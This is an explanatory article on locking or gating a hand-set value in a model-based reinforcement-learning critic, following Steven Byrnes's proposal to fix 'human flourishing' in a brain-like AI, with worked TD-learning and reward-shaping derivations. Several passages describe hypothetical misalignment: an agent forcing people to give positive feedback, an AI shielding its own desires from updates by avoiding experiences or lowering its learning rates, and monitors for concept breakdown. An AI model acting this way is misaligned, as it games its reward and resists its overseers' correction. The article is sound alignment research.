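# Freezing or gating value updates on a hand-assigned concept in model-based reinforcement learning

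## What it means to set a concept's value by hand

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more numerical reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to plan. If one learned part of the agent stores its knowledge and a separate part stores how much it values things, an engineer could find a concept in the first part and write a value for it directly into the second. Ordinary learning would keep revising that value unless the engineer froze it or restricted the updates that reach it.

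The idea belongs to AI alignment research, which tries to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has proposed it for the concept "human flourishing" in a future brain-like AI. The mechanism is easier to see with a concept few people have strong views about, such as the moon.

### How a model-based agent chooses

The world model is the part of the agent that holds its concepts and learns to predict the world. At any moment it produces a thought, which can be a memory, an imagined future, or a plan such as going to the window to look at the moon. A second learned part, the critic or value function, estimates how good the thought is with a single number. If the number is high, the thought stays, and the agent carries it out if it is a plan. Another thought replaces it if the number is low.

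*Valence & Normativity* (Byrnes, 2023, partly rewritten in 2026) describes human decisions in these terms and calls the number "valence". In one example, somebody in bed thinks of getting up. If the thought's valence is positive, it stays and the person probably gets up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it, most likely one that involves staying in bed. The same process turns a wish into a plan. Someone likes the thought of a sandwich for dinner, then thinks of walking to a particular restaurant and eating one there, and the new thought scores well because it includes the sandwich. An agent "wants" a concept in the sense that thoughts containing it score higher, so the agent tends to choose plans that lead to it.

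Reward measures what is good or bad right now, whereas value is a learned forecast of the reward still to come. Fixed code computes reward in an artificial agent, and Byrnes argues that inborn circuits do so in the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), illustrate how forecasts improve with a drive home from work. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes, 40 in all. The original forecast looks 10 minutes too short, and the driver can correct it before the trip ends. The critic likewise learns from the difference between one forecast and the next.

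Such an agent therefore learns from experience in two ways, which Sutton and Barto call model learning and direct reinforcement learning. Byrnes gives everyday examples of both in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a new belief without any change in desires, while a person who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire. The new belief may still change what the person does, because the score of a plan depends on its expected consequences.

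Writing the moon into the reward function instead runs into an obstacle that Byrnes describes in a comment on *Reward Function Design* (2025). A reward function has to be executable code, but people usually describe the motivation they hope for in ordinary language, without specifying which variables in a learned world model stand for, say, a human or a shutdown switch. A world model that starts from random settings has no moon concept until training produces one, so code written beforehand cannot refer to it. An engineer who edits the critic later can refer to the concept if they can find it. The edit gives the agent a desire that did not come from reward, which is the usual source. The reward-maximizing agent that Byrnes sketches in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), for example, starts with no desires.

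### The value formula and the learning rule

A simple critic adds up contributions from the concepts that make up a thought:

V(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(s)

Here s is the current state or thought, the activation fᵢ(s) is how strongly the world model represents concept i in s, and wᵢ is the value of that concept. If the thought of a moon poster activates "moon" at 0.5 and "poster" at 1, and their values are 10 and 1, the thought scores 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 6. A hand-assigned value is a wᵢ that an engineer wrote in. Liking the moon has the same form in Byrnes's account, where the brain has learned to raise the valence of a thought when the moon concept is active.

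Learning runs on the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The reward is r, the next state is s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A positive δ means that things are turning out better than the critic's estimate, a negative δ that they are turning out worse. Each value then changes by

Δwᵢ = α δ fᵢ(s)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because the activation appears in the rule, a strongly active concept absorbs more of the correction than a weakly active one, and an inactive concept absorbs none.

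Additivity is a simplification because it ignores interactions between features. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with the task of balancing a pole. High angular velocity means that the pole is about to fall if it already leans far over, but that it is righting itself if the angle is small. A sum with one term for angle and one for velocity cannot represent this interaction, so the combination needs a feature with its own weight.

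Byrnes defends the additive form as a rough description of the brain's learned guess about valence, which inborn drives can override. He considers an apparent counterexample: a plan to avoid traffic feels good even though traffic feels bad. He suggests that the person mostly pictures clear roads, but says he is unsure of the details. Additivity matters when setting values by hand because a critic with features for combinations can store the moon's value in more than one place. The engineer who set "moon" to 10 may have left the value of "moon behind clouds" unchanged.

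### How ordinary learning wears the value away

Suppose we set the moon's value to w = 10 and every other value to zero. The agent sees the moon with full activation (f = 1), receives no reward, and the episode ends, so the next state's value is zero. With α = 0.1, the TD error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the update lowers the moon's value by 1, to 9. The next encounter gives an error of −9 and lowers the value to 8.1. Each update removes a tenth of what remains, so after n updates the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 3.5 after 10 updates and 0.05 after 50.

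The critic is working correctly. It predicts reward, and no reward followed sightings of the moon, so its prediction of 10 was wrong. If a reward of 2 had followed each sighting, the value would have settled at 2. In Sutton and Barto's basic TD algorithm, the programmer can choose any starting values, because the estimates converge on the true values anyway if the behavior is fixed and the step sizes are suitable. For the additive critic, they derive a resting point that depends on the rewards, the features and how states follow one another, but not on the starting weights. Under ordinary learning, then, a hand-assigned value only sets the starting point, and its influence fades.

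How fast the value fades depends on the setting. Suppose the episode continues with the moon still in view at the next step, and γ = 0.95. The next state then has almost the same inflated value as the present one, so the TD error shrinks to a twentieth of its former size and the value fades slowly. After 50 updates, it is still about 7.8.

The agent's choices also affect how the value changes, because a weight changes only while its concept is active. A high value makes the agent think about the moon and seek it out, so it has more of the unrewarded encounters that lower the value. An agent with enough foresight could instead avoid situations that would change its desires, as Byrnes does when he refuses to try cigarettes for fear that he would start to want them.

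Simulated encounters can also change the value. Sutton and Barto describe Dyna agents, which apply the same learning rule to real transitions and to transitions simulated by the model. In their maze experiment, an agent without simulated updates took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, while an agent with 50 simulated updates per real step took about three. If 50 simulated updates all replayed one unrewarded sighting of the moon, its value would drop from 10 to 0.05 before the agent took another real step. Protecting the value only from updates based on real experience would not prevent this.

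### Locking and gating

An engineer might want the hand-assigned value to persist through training because the reward function is faulty. In Byrnes's example, the reward function includes human feedback, so an agent could score higher by forcing people to give positive feedback. The longer the critic trains, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its errors. A desire that reward cannot change would not shift in this way.

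Locking, or freezing, chosen value parameters means permanently setting their learning rate to zero. But if the world model later represents the concept differently, the locked value cannot follow it to the new representation. Experience also cannot correct the value if the engineer picked the wrong concept.

Gating means applying updates to the chosen values only under stated conditions, or only in part. It can be written as a factor g between 0 and 1 in the learning rule, Δwᵢ = g α δ fᵢ(s), where g may depend on the situation. Someone has to specify the condition correctly, because every update that passes the gate can still introduce the reward function's errors into the value.

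For the moon, with α = 0.1 and full activation throughout, the numbers come out as follows.

| Situation | After 10 updates | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, episode ends without reward | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| No protection, reward of 2 each time | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No protection, moon stays in view (γ = 0.95) | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Gate that passes a tenth of each update, no reward | 9.0 | 6.1 |
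| Lock | 10 | 10 |

A gate that always lets through a small part of each downward update only delays the value's decline. To hold the value indefinitely, a gate must block downward updates completely or admit them only in situations where the engineer would accept the result.

Locking the whole critic would be simpler than protecting one weight in it, but Byrnes considers stopping all its updates after a set time too crude and takes selective schemes more seriously. He grants that a full stop might also make the agent less capable. The agent can plan with the desires it already has, but its learned habits, which save it from planning every step afresh, depend on continued updates. He firmly rules out stopping the world model's learning, because a capable agent has to keep finding out how the world works. A selective lock therefore keeps one value fixed while the rest of the system continues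 to change.

### What can change around a protected value

A lock directly controls the value parameter, w for "moon". An engineer can check at any later date that w is still 10, but this is weak evidence that the agent still wants the moon, because a thought's score also depends on the other weights and on the activations.

The unlocked weights can cancel the effect of the locked one, which is called compensation. For example, "night sky" is usually active when "moon" is. If moon sightings go unrewarded, the TD error can no longer lower the weight for "moon", but it still lowers the weight for "night sky", so the total value of the scene falls.

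The representation can also change. Byrnes describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that shift as an agent learns and thinks more. Suppose that further training leads the world model to represent the moon mostly through a new feature. On a moonlit night, the old feature, whose value is locked at 10, now reaches an activation of only 0.2, while the new one reaches 0.8 but has a value of zero. The scene used to score 10 and now scores 2. The old feature may also have come to respond to street lamps, so that a street at night scores 10. A value that stays attached to an old representation after the concept has shifted to a new one is a stale value. Byrnes mentions one possible outcome, in which the agent abandons a confused old concept, builds new ones that start out neutral, and becomes indifferent to the thing its designers meant it to care about. The representation can change even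 if the agent learns nothing new about the moon. Neuroscientists use the term representation drift for changes over time in the neural activity that represents the same thing.

To judge such a scheme, one has to ask what it holds fixed, what keeps learning, and what the error changes. The last question is the easiest to overlook. A lock stops the TD error from changing one parameter but does not eliminate the error. If "moon" is the only active concept, the TD error is −10 at every unrewarded sighting, indefinitely, and nothing changes. If "night sky" is also active and free to learn, the error changes its value instead. In an agent whose world model also learns from the critic's errors, the error can change the moon concept itself.

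## The proposal to fix the value of "human flourishing" in a brain-like AI, 2022 to 2026

Byrnes has worked on this proposal since 2022 and has become less confident in it. It concerns "brain-like" AI, a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, with learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. He first suggested freezing the predictors that supply the agent's reward, then turned to editing its critic directly. By 2026 he leaned against locking values at all.

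### Frozen Thought Assessors

The earliest version of the proposal appears in a series of introductory essays from 2022. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, learned predictors called Thought Assessors respond to the current thought by triggering reactions such as salivation or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them, the critic, outputs valence. The designers of a brain-like AI could choose other assessors. One might respond to "this plan involves me being helpful", another to "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". Byrnes also imagines 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, whose only purpose would be to help programmers monitor the agent's thoughts.

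The scores for safety and for the task would feed into the agent's reward. Byrnes advises against simply adding them up, because an extremely high score on one could then make up for catastrophic scores on the others. He would rather apply strongly diminishing returns, or perhaps a minimum acceptable score on each.

Byrnes suggests training the assessors by showing the AI many online videos while people label them second by second. For "human flourishing", people would mark good examples of it and moments when somebody says the words. The assessors would learn to predict these labels from what the AI is thinking. Before deployment, the engineers would turn off the labels and freeze the assessors by setting their error signals to zero.

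This scheme avoids the problem that eroded the moon's value. If reward comes from the frozen assessor, thoughts of flourishing keep producing reward, so TD learning keeps their value in the critic high. The scheme then depends on whether the assessor still responds to flourishing.

Byrnes doubted that it would. He suggested that the AI might have to go back to labeled video from time to time so that the assessors could keep up with its growing world model. This would be a gate that opens only during labeled sessions and blocks updates from ordinary experience. But the sessions could correct an assessor only on matters that people had filmed and knew how to label. Byrnes agreed with a reader who objected that if the AI became more intelligent after deployment, its designers could not tell whether an assessor had started to generalize wrongly.

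He described two ways in which a frozen assessor might lead to disaster. In one, the assessor keeps its meaning, but no possible future matches it perfectly, and a very powerful AI pursues the best match it can find. The AI might stop human society from ever changing, since change would spoil the match, or replace people with an endless video game about simulated people. In the other, the world model drifts as the AI learns, until the assessor responds to something random.

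A monitoring program might at least detect when the agent's concepts are breaking down. Byrnes lists possible signs: an assessor becomes very uncertain, assessors start to disagree after previously agreeing, the TD error flips between positive and negative while the agent considers one plan, or the world model settles on an interpretation to which it assigns a very low probability. He is cautiously optimistic about detection, but has no good answer for what should happen after a breakdown is detected.

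One response is to give any such plan a negative value. The agent then does nothing when in doubt, and if it is always in doubt, its programmers will probably reduce its caution until it does something useful. Another is to shut the agent down and have people work out what it was thinking and assign a value by hand. The agent could also want to ask for clarification, but this desire also depends on a learned concept that can fail in unfamiliar situations, such as when the supervisor is drunk or the agent asks a leading question.

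Byrnes last revised the essay in January 2026. He kept the freezing step, the doubt about it and the warning about drift unchanged, but became more pessimistic about some of the surrounding ideas. In the 2024 version, he doubted the shutdown procedure because tools for reading an AI's thoughts would probably be too unreliable. He now adds that people would be too slow and too few to respond to the alarm as often as he expects it to go off.

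### Writing the value into the critic

In 2023, Byrnes described a simpler plan in which engineers edit the critic itself. He called it the least bad plan he knew and said he could not tell whether it would lead to a good future.

An AI that has taken in a great deal of human language will have learned what people mean by "human flourishing". To find this concept, the engineers can record which parts of the AI's network become active when a character in a video says the phrase. Those parts might instead represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or even someone saying them in a video. Byrnes therefore wants the engineers to study when those parts are active and what they connect to before using them.

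They also have to edit the value of flourishing after the AI understands the concept but before it is able or willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there is a gap between these two stages. Keeping the AI in an isolated environment might help, as might an initial period in which it only watches and predicts.

Next, the engineers set the value of the concept extremely high and perhaps set every other value to zero. This makes the agent favor thoughts about flourishing, but it is less obvious why the agent would oppose a plan to destroy flourishing. For an agent that values the moon, the additive formula should give a high score to the thought of blowing up the moon, because that thought includes the moon. Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, with the moon first present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the change, much as the TD error does. If the moon is worth 10, the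 change is 0 − 10 = −10. He leaves out the details and says he is still somewhat unsure of them.

An agent that assigns a nonzero value only to "human flourishing" might be incompetent. For example, it might not recharge its battery, because recharging has no value of its own. A perfect planner would see that recharging eventually helps people flourish, and the thought combining the two would score well. A real agent cannot reason its way back to flourishing before every small action, so it needs to value useful steps directly.

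Byrnes therefore modifies the plan so that the old values fade gradually instead of dropping to zero at once, while the learning algorithm gives new value to whatever helps bring about flourishing. He expects these things to gain some value after a few repetitions, though less than flourishing itself.

Flourishing may end up valued only slightly more than the means to it. Suppose that flourishing has a fixed value of 100, there is no other reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. The value of a situation that reliably leads to flourishing at the next step then moves toward 95, and the value of the situation before that moves toward about 90. Byrnes sees a danger that the agent, whose code does not distinguish means from ends, might reflect on its life and choose the means over flourishing. He hopes that flourishing stays the strongest desire, or at least that other desires do not override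 it entirely.

The method partly determines the choice of concept. Byrnes thinks that the target must be a single concept in the world model, not a thought assembled from several parts, and that it must have recognizable examples. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, because he has no idea what it would look like in practice. To find the concept "I am being helpful", engineers would probably have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, which they could not tell from its actions. Labeled videos do not solve this problem, because they show someone else's behavior, such as Alice deceiving Bob. An AI that dislikes being deceptive itself may be safe, but one that dislikes deception by people might try to take control of them.

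Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, described a similar edit in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). Engineers would prompt the AI to think about a goal, such as helping humans get what they want, and press a "set value to max" button while it did so. The button would strengthen every connection into the critic from the concepts active at that moment. The critic would steer the agent's planning immediately and train new habits over time.

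The prompt saves the engineers from searching the network, but the button raises the value of everything that is active. If the AI is also thinking about the person who gave the prompt, its concept of that person gains value too. Herd says that his method does not solve how to interpret the AI's representations. He also lists "value shift and representational shift over time" as unsolved, and a lock would have to withstand both.

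A commenter doubted that the critic holds all of a person's preferences, because most people do not want heroin even though it would excite the brain's reward system. The commenter attributed this reluctance to the actor, the part of the system that selects actions and retains habits from past learning. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the outcomes people predict, including withdrawal and addiction. He thought the main question was whether engineers can reprogram the critic once the actor and the world model have learned enough.

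Another commenter feared that if the critic could assign value to any abstraction, the agent would be rewarded for daydreaming. Herd answered that experience would correct such mistakes. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining a delicious meal is still hungry by evening and learns to value the daydream less. This defense requires the critic to keep learning, so it would not work for a locked value.

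A reader of Byrnes's plan raised a related objection, that desires mature through experience, as when a child who loves sweets eats too many, feels sick and wants them less. The reader expected any attempt to load an AI with good values and lock them in to fail. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately left this process out, apart from the single edit, and that the plan was very unlike human psychology in this respect. He was concerned with what the AI wants when it becomes dangerous, because if it released a plague, regretting it later would not help anyone.

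### A global stop or a patch

The 2023 plan did not specify how to protect the edit from later learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes writes that engineers could either turn off all updates to the agent's desires or change the learning algorithm so that the desire for flourishing never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong. He considers the second option more realistic.

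He uses "over-sculpting" for updates that copy the reward function's errors into the agent's desires, and "under-sculpting" for stopping or limiting the updates. The flourishing plan is an extreme case of under-sculpting. A commenter pointed out that the terms suggest a happy medium, whereas an agent can have both problems at once.

Engineers often stop training a machine learning model early because it tends to learn the true pattern before the noise in its data. Byrnes argues against a global stop because this approach would help with desires only if the intended desire were simpler than the faulty alternatives, which he doubts. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the agent to model what another person believes, but the agent would probably learn the second one first, because people visibly react when they catch someone, and then there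 would be no good moment to stop.

This argument applies to desires an agent learns from reward, and a hand-assigned value does not have to win that race. Stopping all value updates after the edit has a different drawback, because the agent could no longer learn to value useful means such as a charged battery. It would also preserve any unwanted desires the engineers had failed to remove.

The patch lets the agent keep learning new desires. Byrnes does not provide code for it, but a simple version is easy to write in the additive critic's notation. If w* is the value of flourishing, the rule sets Δw* = 0 and caps every other value at some fraction of w*, such as a tenth. With w* at 100, no other concept's value could exceed 10, but a thought that fully activates eleven concepts at that limit would score 110 and beat a thought about flourishing alone. To make flourishing win every time, an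 engineer would also have to limit the combined score of the other concepts.

Such limits might make the agent lose some useful habits. Where the agent must update its desires, Byrnes thinks engineers can probably keep the resulting desires too weak to override the protected one. He concludes that under-sculpting is compatible with very powerful AI, but has no experiment to support this.

Byrnes also mentions a similar plan that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 in "Just Retarget the Search". Wentworth expects a single learned structure to contain both beliefs and desires, whereas Byrnes expects a separate structure for each, with connections between them. If Wentworth is right, it would be harder to freeze desires while beliefs keep changing, because the same parameters might carry both.

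The agent might also protect its desires without any patch. Byrnes considers this the default for an AI that cares about the distant future, because it would achieve less of what it wants now if its desires changed. It could avoid experiences that would change them, lower its own learning rates, or build a button that lets it inspect and undo updates before they take effect. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether the engineers like the desires it has at that point.

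### The objection from changing concepts

Byrnes's main objection to his own proposal is that the associations that make up "human flourishing", such as health, friendship and freedom, usually occur together but may stop doing so after the edit, as the AI learns more or considers actions that nobody has taken before. A plan the AI considers may then fit some of these associations very well and others badly. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. It is unclear whether this is helpful, because it might make the person happier while going against what they ask for.

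A person who faces such a case can think about it from several angles and notice how each one feels. Byrnes holds that these feelings ultimately come from inborn social drives, which provide an independent check on the concept. The edited AI has no such drives. It might abandon the concept and become indifferent, form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

He suspects that people underestimate this problem because they use "human flourishing" largely as a synonym for "good". When somebody asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their moral reactions and say yes if the future seems good to them. The concept appears to generalize extremely well because people use these reactions to apply it to new cases. An AI that has learned the phrase from examples does not have those reactions.

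Several readers disagreed. One guessed that the language model Claude Opus 4 would come closer to Byrnes's moral judgments than most people would after a day of reflection. Another argued that much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, which a world model can learn. This reader noted that for most of history, people with ordinary social instincts lived beside slaves and had no objection to slavery.

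Byrnes told the second reader that he might have been thinking about the supposed illusion "kinda wrong" and might write more about it, but he kept his broader worry. He thinks language models judge such cases well mainly because they learn by imitating human writing, and he expects later AI systems to rely less on imitation or not use it at all. The disagreement matters for the plan because fixing the value of "flourishing" would be far less dangerous if the world model extended the concept much as people do.

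A more clearly defined concept could avoid the problem, but it would have to stay unambiguous in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three conditions, though he does not think the search is obviously hopeless.

Researchers also disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others imagine an AI that gradually goes astray or produces a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans toward expecting the more blatant failures, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

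### Freezing the concept as well

If the trouble comes from attaching a fixed value to a changing concept, engineers could try to freeze the concept too. The reader who raised the example of slavery saw no general solution for situations far outside an AI's experience, except perhaps a pure conservatism that freezes "both the values and the representations they are based on".

Freezing the whole world model would keep the value attached to the same representation, but the agent would also stop learning about the world, and Byrnes considers that learning indispensable. The agent could not form a concept for a new technology, let alone judge how it would affect people.

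Freezing only the concept of flourishing would let the agent keep learning about everything else, but the concept depends on other parts of the world model. If it becomes active when the features for "healthy" and "free" are active, a change in either feature changes what the frozen concept responds to. The engineers would have to freeze those features too, along with whatever they depend on. Even if they succeeded, the agent could still build a second, better concept of flourishing and use it in its plans. The frozen concept would keep its value but might rarely become active.

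In a discussion of the 2022 essay, another reader proposed an "ontological lock". The designers would force the AI to describe the world in a fixed vocabulary, such as objects in three-dimensional space, so that their code could refer to those objects directly. The reader thought this would stop an AI from confusing happy people with pictures of happy people. But the AI would probably not count a digital copy of a human mind as a person unless its programmers told it to.

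Byrnes doubted that objects in space are a promising basis for things people care about, such as "honesty", "solar cell efficiency" and "daytime". Wentworth, whose research seeks precise definitions of concepts, replied that a concept need not be tied to one place. For example, light meters all over a city give high readings at the same time, and "daytime" is the information they have in common. He expects an advanced AI to form new concepts of this general kind, which people could in principle understand. If so, a later world model might represent flourishing in a recognizable way, and engineers could reattach the value to it. Byrnes remained mildly skeptical, because the definition would also have to work in any future world that the AI might create.

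### The two dilemmas of 2026

By 2026, Byrnes was putting most of his effort into a different approach, which would give an AI reward signals modeled on human social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published that July, he says he is "much more pessimistic" about the main alternative, the family of plans that includes the flourishing proposal. But the question of when to stop updating also arises in the new approach, and he presents it as two dilemmas.

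He calls one of them the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose a system labels situations as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and an AI's assessors learn from the labels. If the learning never stops, the AI eventually reaches situations, perhaps through new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and it learns to pursue whatever gets the label. If the learning stops, the AI's understanding of the world keeps changing, and the earlier lessons lose their original meaning.

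The "value drift dilemma" is about whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If the designers do not, they cannot predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral progress, and the AI may break under the same changes.

Byrnes writes that every branch of both dilemmas seems unacceptable to him. He kept rejecting an approach because of one branch, then rejecting its replacement because of the other, until he began to suspect that no good solution exists. He now considers that inference a mistake. Both dilemmas would apply to the human future even if advanced AI were impossible, since people's values and ideas change too.

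If he has to choose, Byrnes mostly favors continuing to update and not locking values in, which he notes is how human societies already work. The flourishing plan takes the other option in both cases. Between the publication of these notes and the end of August 2026, he posted six more essays, none with a title that suggests a return to the plan.

Byrnes's current favorite proposal is an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people about it, even when they do not want to hear it. It would study how to make the world safe from more dangerous AI and explain its conclusions before anyone deployed radically new technology. This would delay some of the changes that make old labels misleading, but not all of them. Byrnes thinks careful philosophical reasoning alone could overturn an AI's basic concepts.

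He also withdraws a benefit he claimed for under-sculpting in 2025. He had linked it to human kindness, partly because he thinks the brain's learned detector of other people updates only when people are present. He now says that pausing updates produces things like phobias and aversion to risk but does not by itself make an agent kind, and that kindness depends on pointing the reward function at the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

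Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, still has a role in the new approach. To give an AI something like compassion, its designers need to connect the reward function to the AI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans toward letting the AI learn these concepts by watching people and then having programmers find and label them. He acknowledges that the updating dilemma applies here too, because a label attached to "sadness" can become outdated just as a value attached to "flourishing" can.

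For the values that matter most, he would rely on the AI's own foresight. A commenter on the notes similarly suggested that an AI that changes itself automatically in response to feedback has little to keep its original values in place, whereas one that can predict where a series of changes will lead may refuse a step because the series ends in torture. The commenter didn't want the AI to defend arbitrary concepts from its early training just as firmly, and thought it would need a decent starting point and some commitment to defer to human feedback.

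An agent of this kind would gate its own updates, judging each one by what it already wants. The engineers would not have to code the gate's condition, but they would have to get the agent's values roughly right before it started to protect them.

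## A small critic with one locked weight

The flourishing plan requires a concept's value to stay high after the engineers set it. Locking the concept's weight doesn't guarantee this, though it seems to be the simplest method. Even in a critic with only two features, the agent can stop pursuing the concept while the locked weight stays unchanged.

### Two features

Let c be 1 when the moon concept is active and 0 when it is not, and lock its weight at 10. Let x do the same for "night sky", with a weight w that starts at zero and is free to learn:

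V = 10c + wx

Suppose the moon and the night sky always appear together, and each sighting brings a reward of 2 and ends the episode, so the true return is 2. At the first sighting the critic predicts 10, so the TD error is 2 − 10 = −8. The lock blocks the update to the moon's weight, but with α = 0.1 the night sky's weight w falls by 0.8, and the prediction falls to 9.2. The scene loses value exactly as fast as it did with an unprotected moon weight and the same reward. Eventually w settles at −8 and V falls to 2, so the agent values a moonlit night only at the reward it brings.

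Now suppose the night sky appears equally often without the moon, and those nights also bring a return of 2. Moonlit nights push w toward −8, and moonless nights push it toward 2, so w settles halfway, at −3, where the two errors balance. A moonlit night then scores 7, which is 5 too high, and a moonless night scores −3, which is 5 too low. The lock preserves part of the assigned value, but the agent now assigns a negative value to moonless nights, even though they bring the same return as moonlit ones.

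More generally, if the moon is present in a fraction p of night skies, w settles at 2 − 10p. A moonlit night then scores 12 − 10p and a moonless one 2 − 10p. The gap is always 10, so an agent choosing between the two still strongly prefers the moonlit night. Its other choices depend on p. For example, if reading a book is worth 5, the agent prefers the book to a moonlit night when p exceeds 0.7.

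With many unlocked features, the result for these one-step episodes is

V = V₀ + 10(c − ĉ)

where V₀ is the prediction the critic would have learned from the unlocked features alone, and ĉ is the best estimate of c that a weighted sum of those features can give. The lock preserves only the part of the concept that the other features fail to predict. In the first example they predict the moon perfectly (ĉ = 1), so nothing survives. In the second, ĉ is 0.5 on every night, which gives 2 + 5 = 7 and 2 − 5 = −3. This formula and the two examples are original derivations from the learning rule, not published results.

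A rich world model makes the problem worse. It presumably infers the moon's presence from other features, such as a pale disc, darkness and a position above the horizon. If the critic also receives those features as inputs, it can reconstruct much of the moon concept and subtract the moon's value. Even a constant term, which most neural networks have, is an unlocked feature that is always active.

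The simple version of Byrnes's patch, which locks one weight and caps the others, does not prevent this compensation. The cap limits how high the other weights can rise, but compensation lowers them. A lower limit would help, but the compensation can be spread across several features. If no weight may fall below −1, eight features that always accompany the moon can still contribute −8 in total.

### A locked value acts like a shaping reward

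The same cancellation occurs in longer episodes and with more complicated critics. Let Φ(s) be any fixed term in the critic, such as 10c, and let U(s) be everything that remains free to learn, so that V = Φ + U. If learning uses the TD error of the whole sum, the joint TD error, then

δ = r + γ[Φ(s′) + U(s′)] − [Φ(s) + U(s)]

which rearranges to

δ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γU(s′) − U(s)

This is the ordinary TD error for U alone, with F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to the reward. The unlocked part therefore learns as if the agent's reward included F.

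Researchers already knew this extra reward from work on shaping, which gives a learning agent additional rewards to guide it toward a goal. Shaping can go wrong, as it did in an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm that Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point because part of each circle earned the reward.

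Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assigned each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and made the extra reward for each step equal to the discounted change in potential. When the cyclist rides away from the goal, it then loses the extra reward it gained by approaching. They proved that such rewards never change which behavior is best. Klassen adds the corollary that, under any policy, the value of each state with shaping equals its ordinary value minus Φ(s).

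For a locked value, this means U converges to the ordinary value minus Φ, so the sum Φ + U converges to the ordinary value. Suppose the agent walks from a dark room to a window, sees the moon, receives a reward of 2, and the episode ends. With Φ = 10 at the window, zero elsewhere and γ = 0.95, the extra reward is 9.5 for arriving and −10 for leaving. From the room, these cancel, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. At the window, only the loss remains, so U there is 2 − 10 = −8. The agent ends up valuing the window at 2 and the room at 1.9, as it would have without the assigned value.

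The theorem makes shaping safe for designers who want to speed up learning without changing its outcome, but it also means that the same shaping can't give the agent a lasting extra desire.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two agents that store Q-values, estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state, in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the ordinary reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amounts at every step of learning.

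Locking a term adds Φ back onto the first learner's table, making that table identical to the second learner's. In such an agent, locking Φ while everything else learns from the joint error has the same effect as starting the values at Φ and locking nothing. This is why the moonlit night in the two-feature example lost its value as fast as an unprotected one.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", because two learners rarely see the same sequence of samples. These conditions are easier to meet for a locked value, because the agent with the lock and the agent with the starting value act on the same totals and so make the same choices, apart from chance.

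The cancellation is complete only under certain conditions:

- Φ is a fixed function of the state and counts as zero once an episode has ended.
- U is flexible enough to represent the ordinary value minus Φ. Wiewiora left open what happens when an agent's representation of states is too limited for this.
- The agent keeps gathering experience of the states in question.
- Learning converges. Without discounting, the proof also requires every way of behaving to reach a final state eventually.

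If U is an additive critic that cannot reproduce Φ exactly, the remainder survives, just as 10(c − ĉ) did in the two-feature example.

Convergence is the hardest condition to guarantee in deep learning. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, cite existing guarantees for additive critics and for certain wide neural networks that learn from their own current behavior. They know of none for a deep network whose policy keeps changing while it learns from a mixture of old and new experience, which is how many practical agents work.

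A value that eventually cancels, leaving the agent's final preferences unchanged, can still affect what the agent does while it learns. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic goal-finding tasks, an agent whose starting values are too low may take exponential time to reach the goal, while one with optimistic starting values takes only polynomial time. An assigned value could therefore determine which parts of the world an agent explores first.

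### Deep agents with a frozen random value

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) used this temporary effect on purpose in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built agents with a frozen term in the value function because an agent that has never received a reward tends to predict zero everywhere, and so has no reason to try anything new.

Their agent has an ensemble of value networks. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a "prior" network whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the TD targets. This is the joint error with a random Φ. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and follows its values until the episode ends.

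In places the agent knows well, every trainable network has learned to cancel its own prior, so the members' predictions agree. In places the agent has not visited, the networks have not been trained to do this, and some member will probably predict a high value. When the agent follows that member's predictions, it goes to the unvisited place, even if getting there takes many steps.

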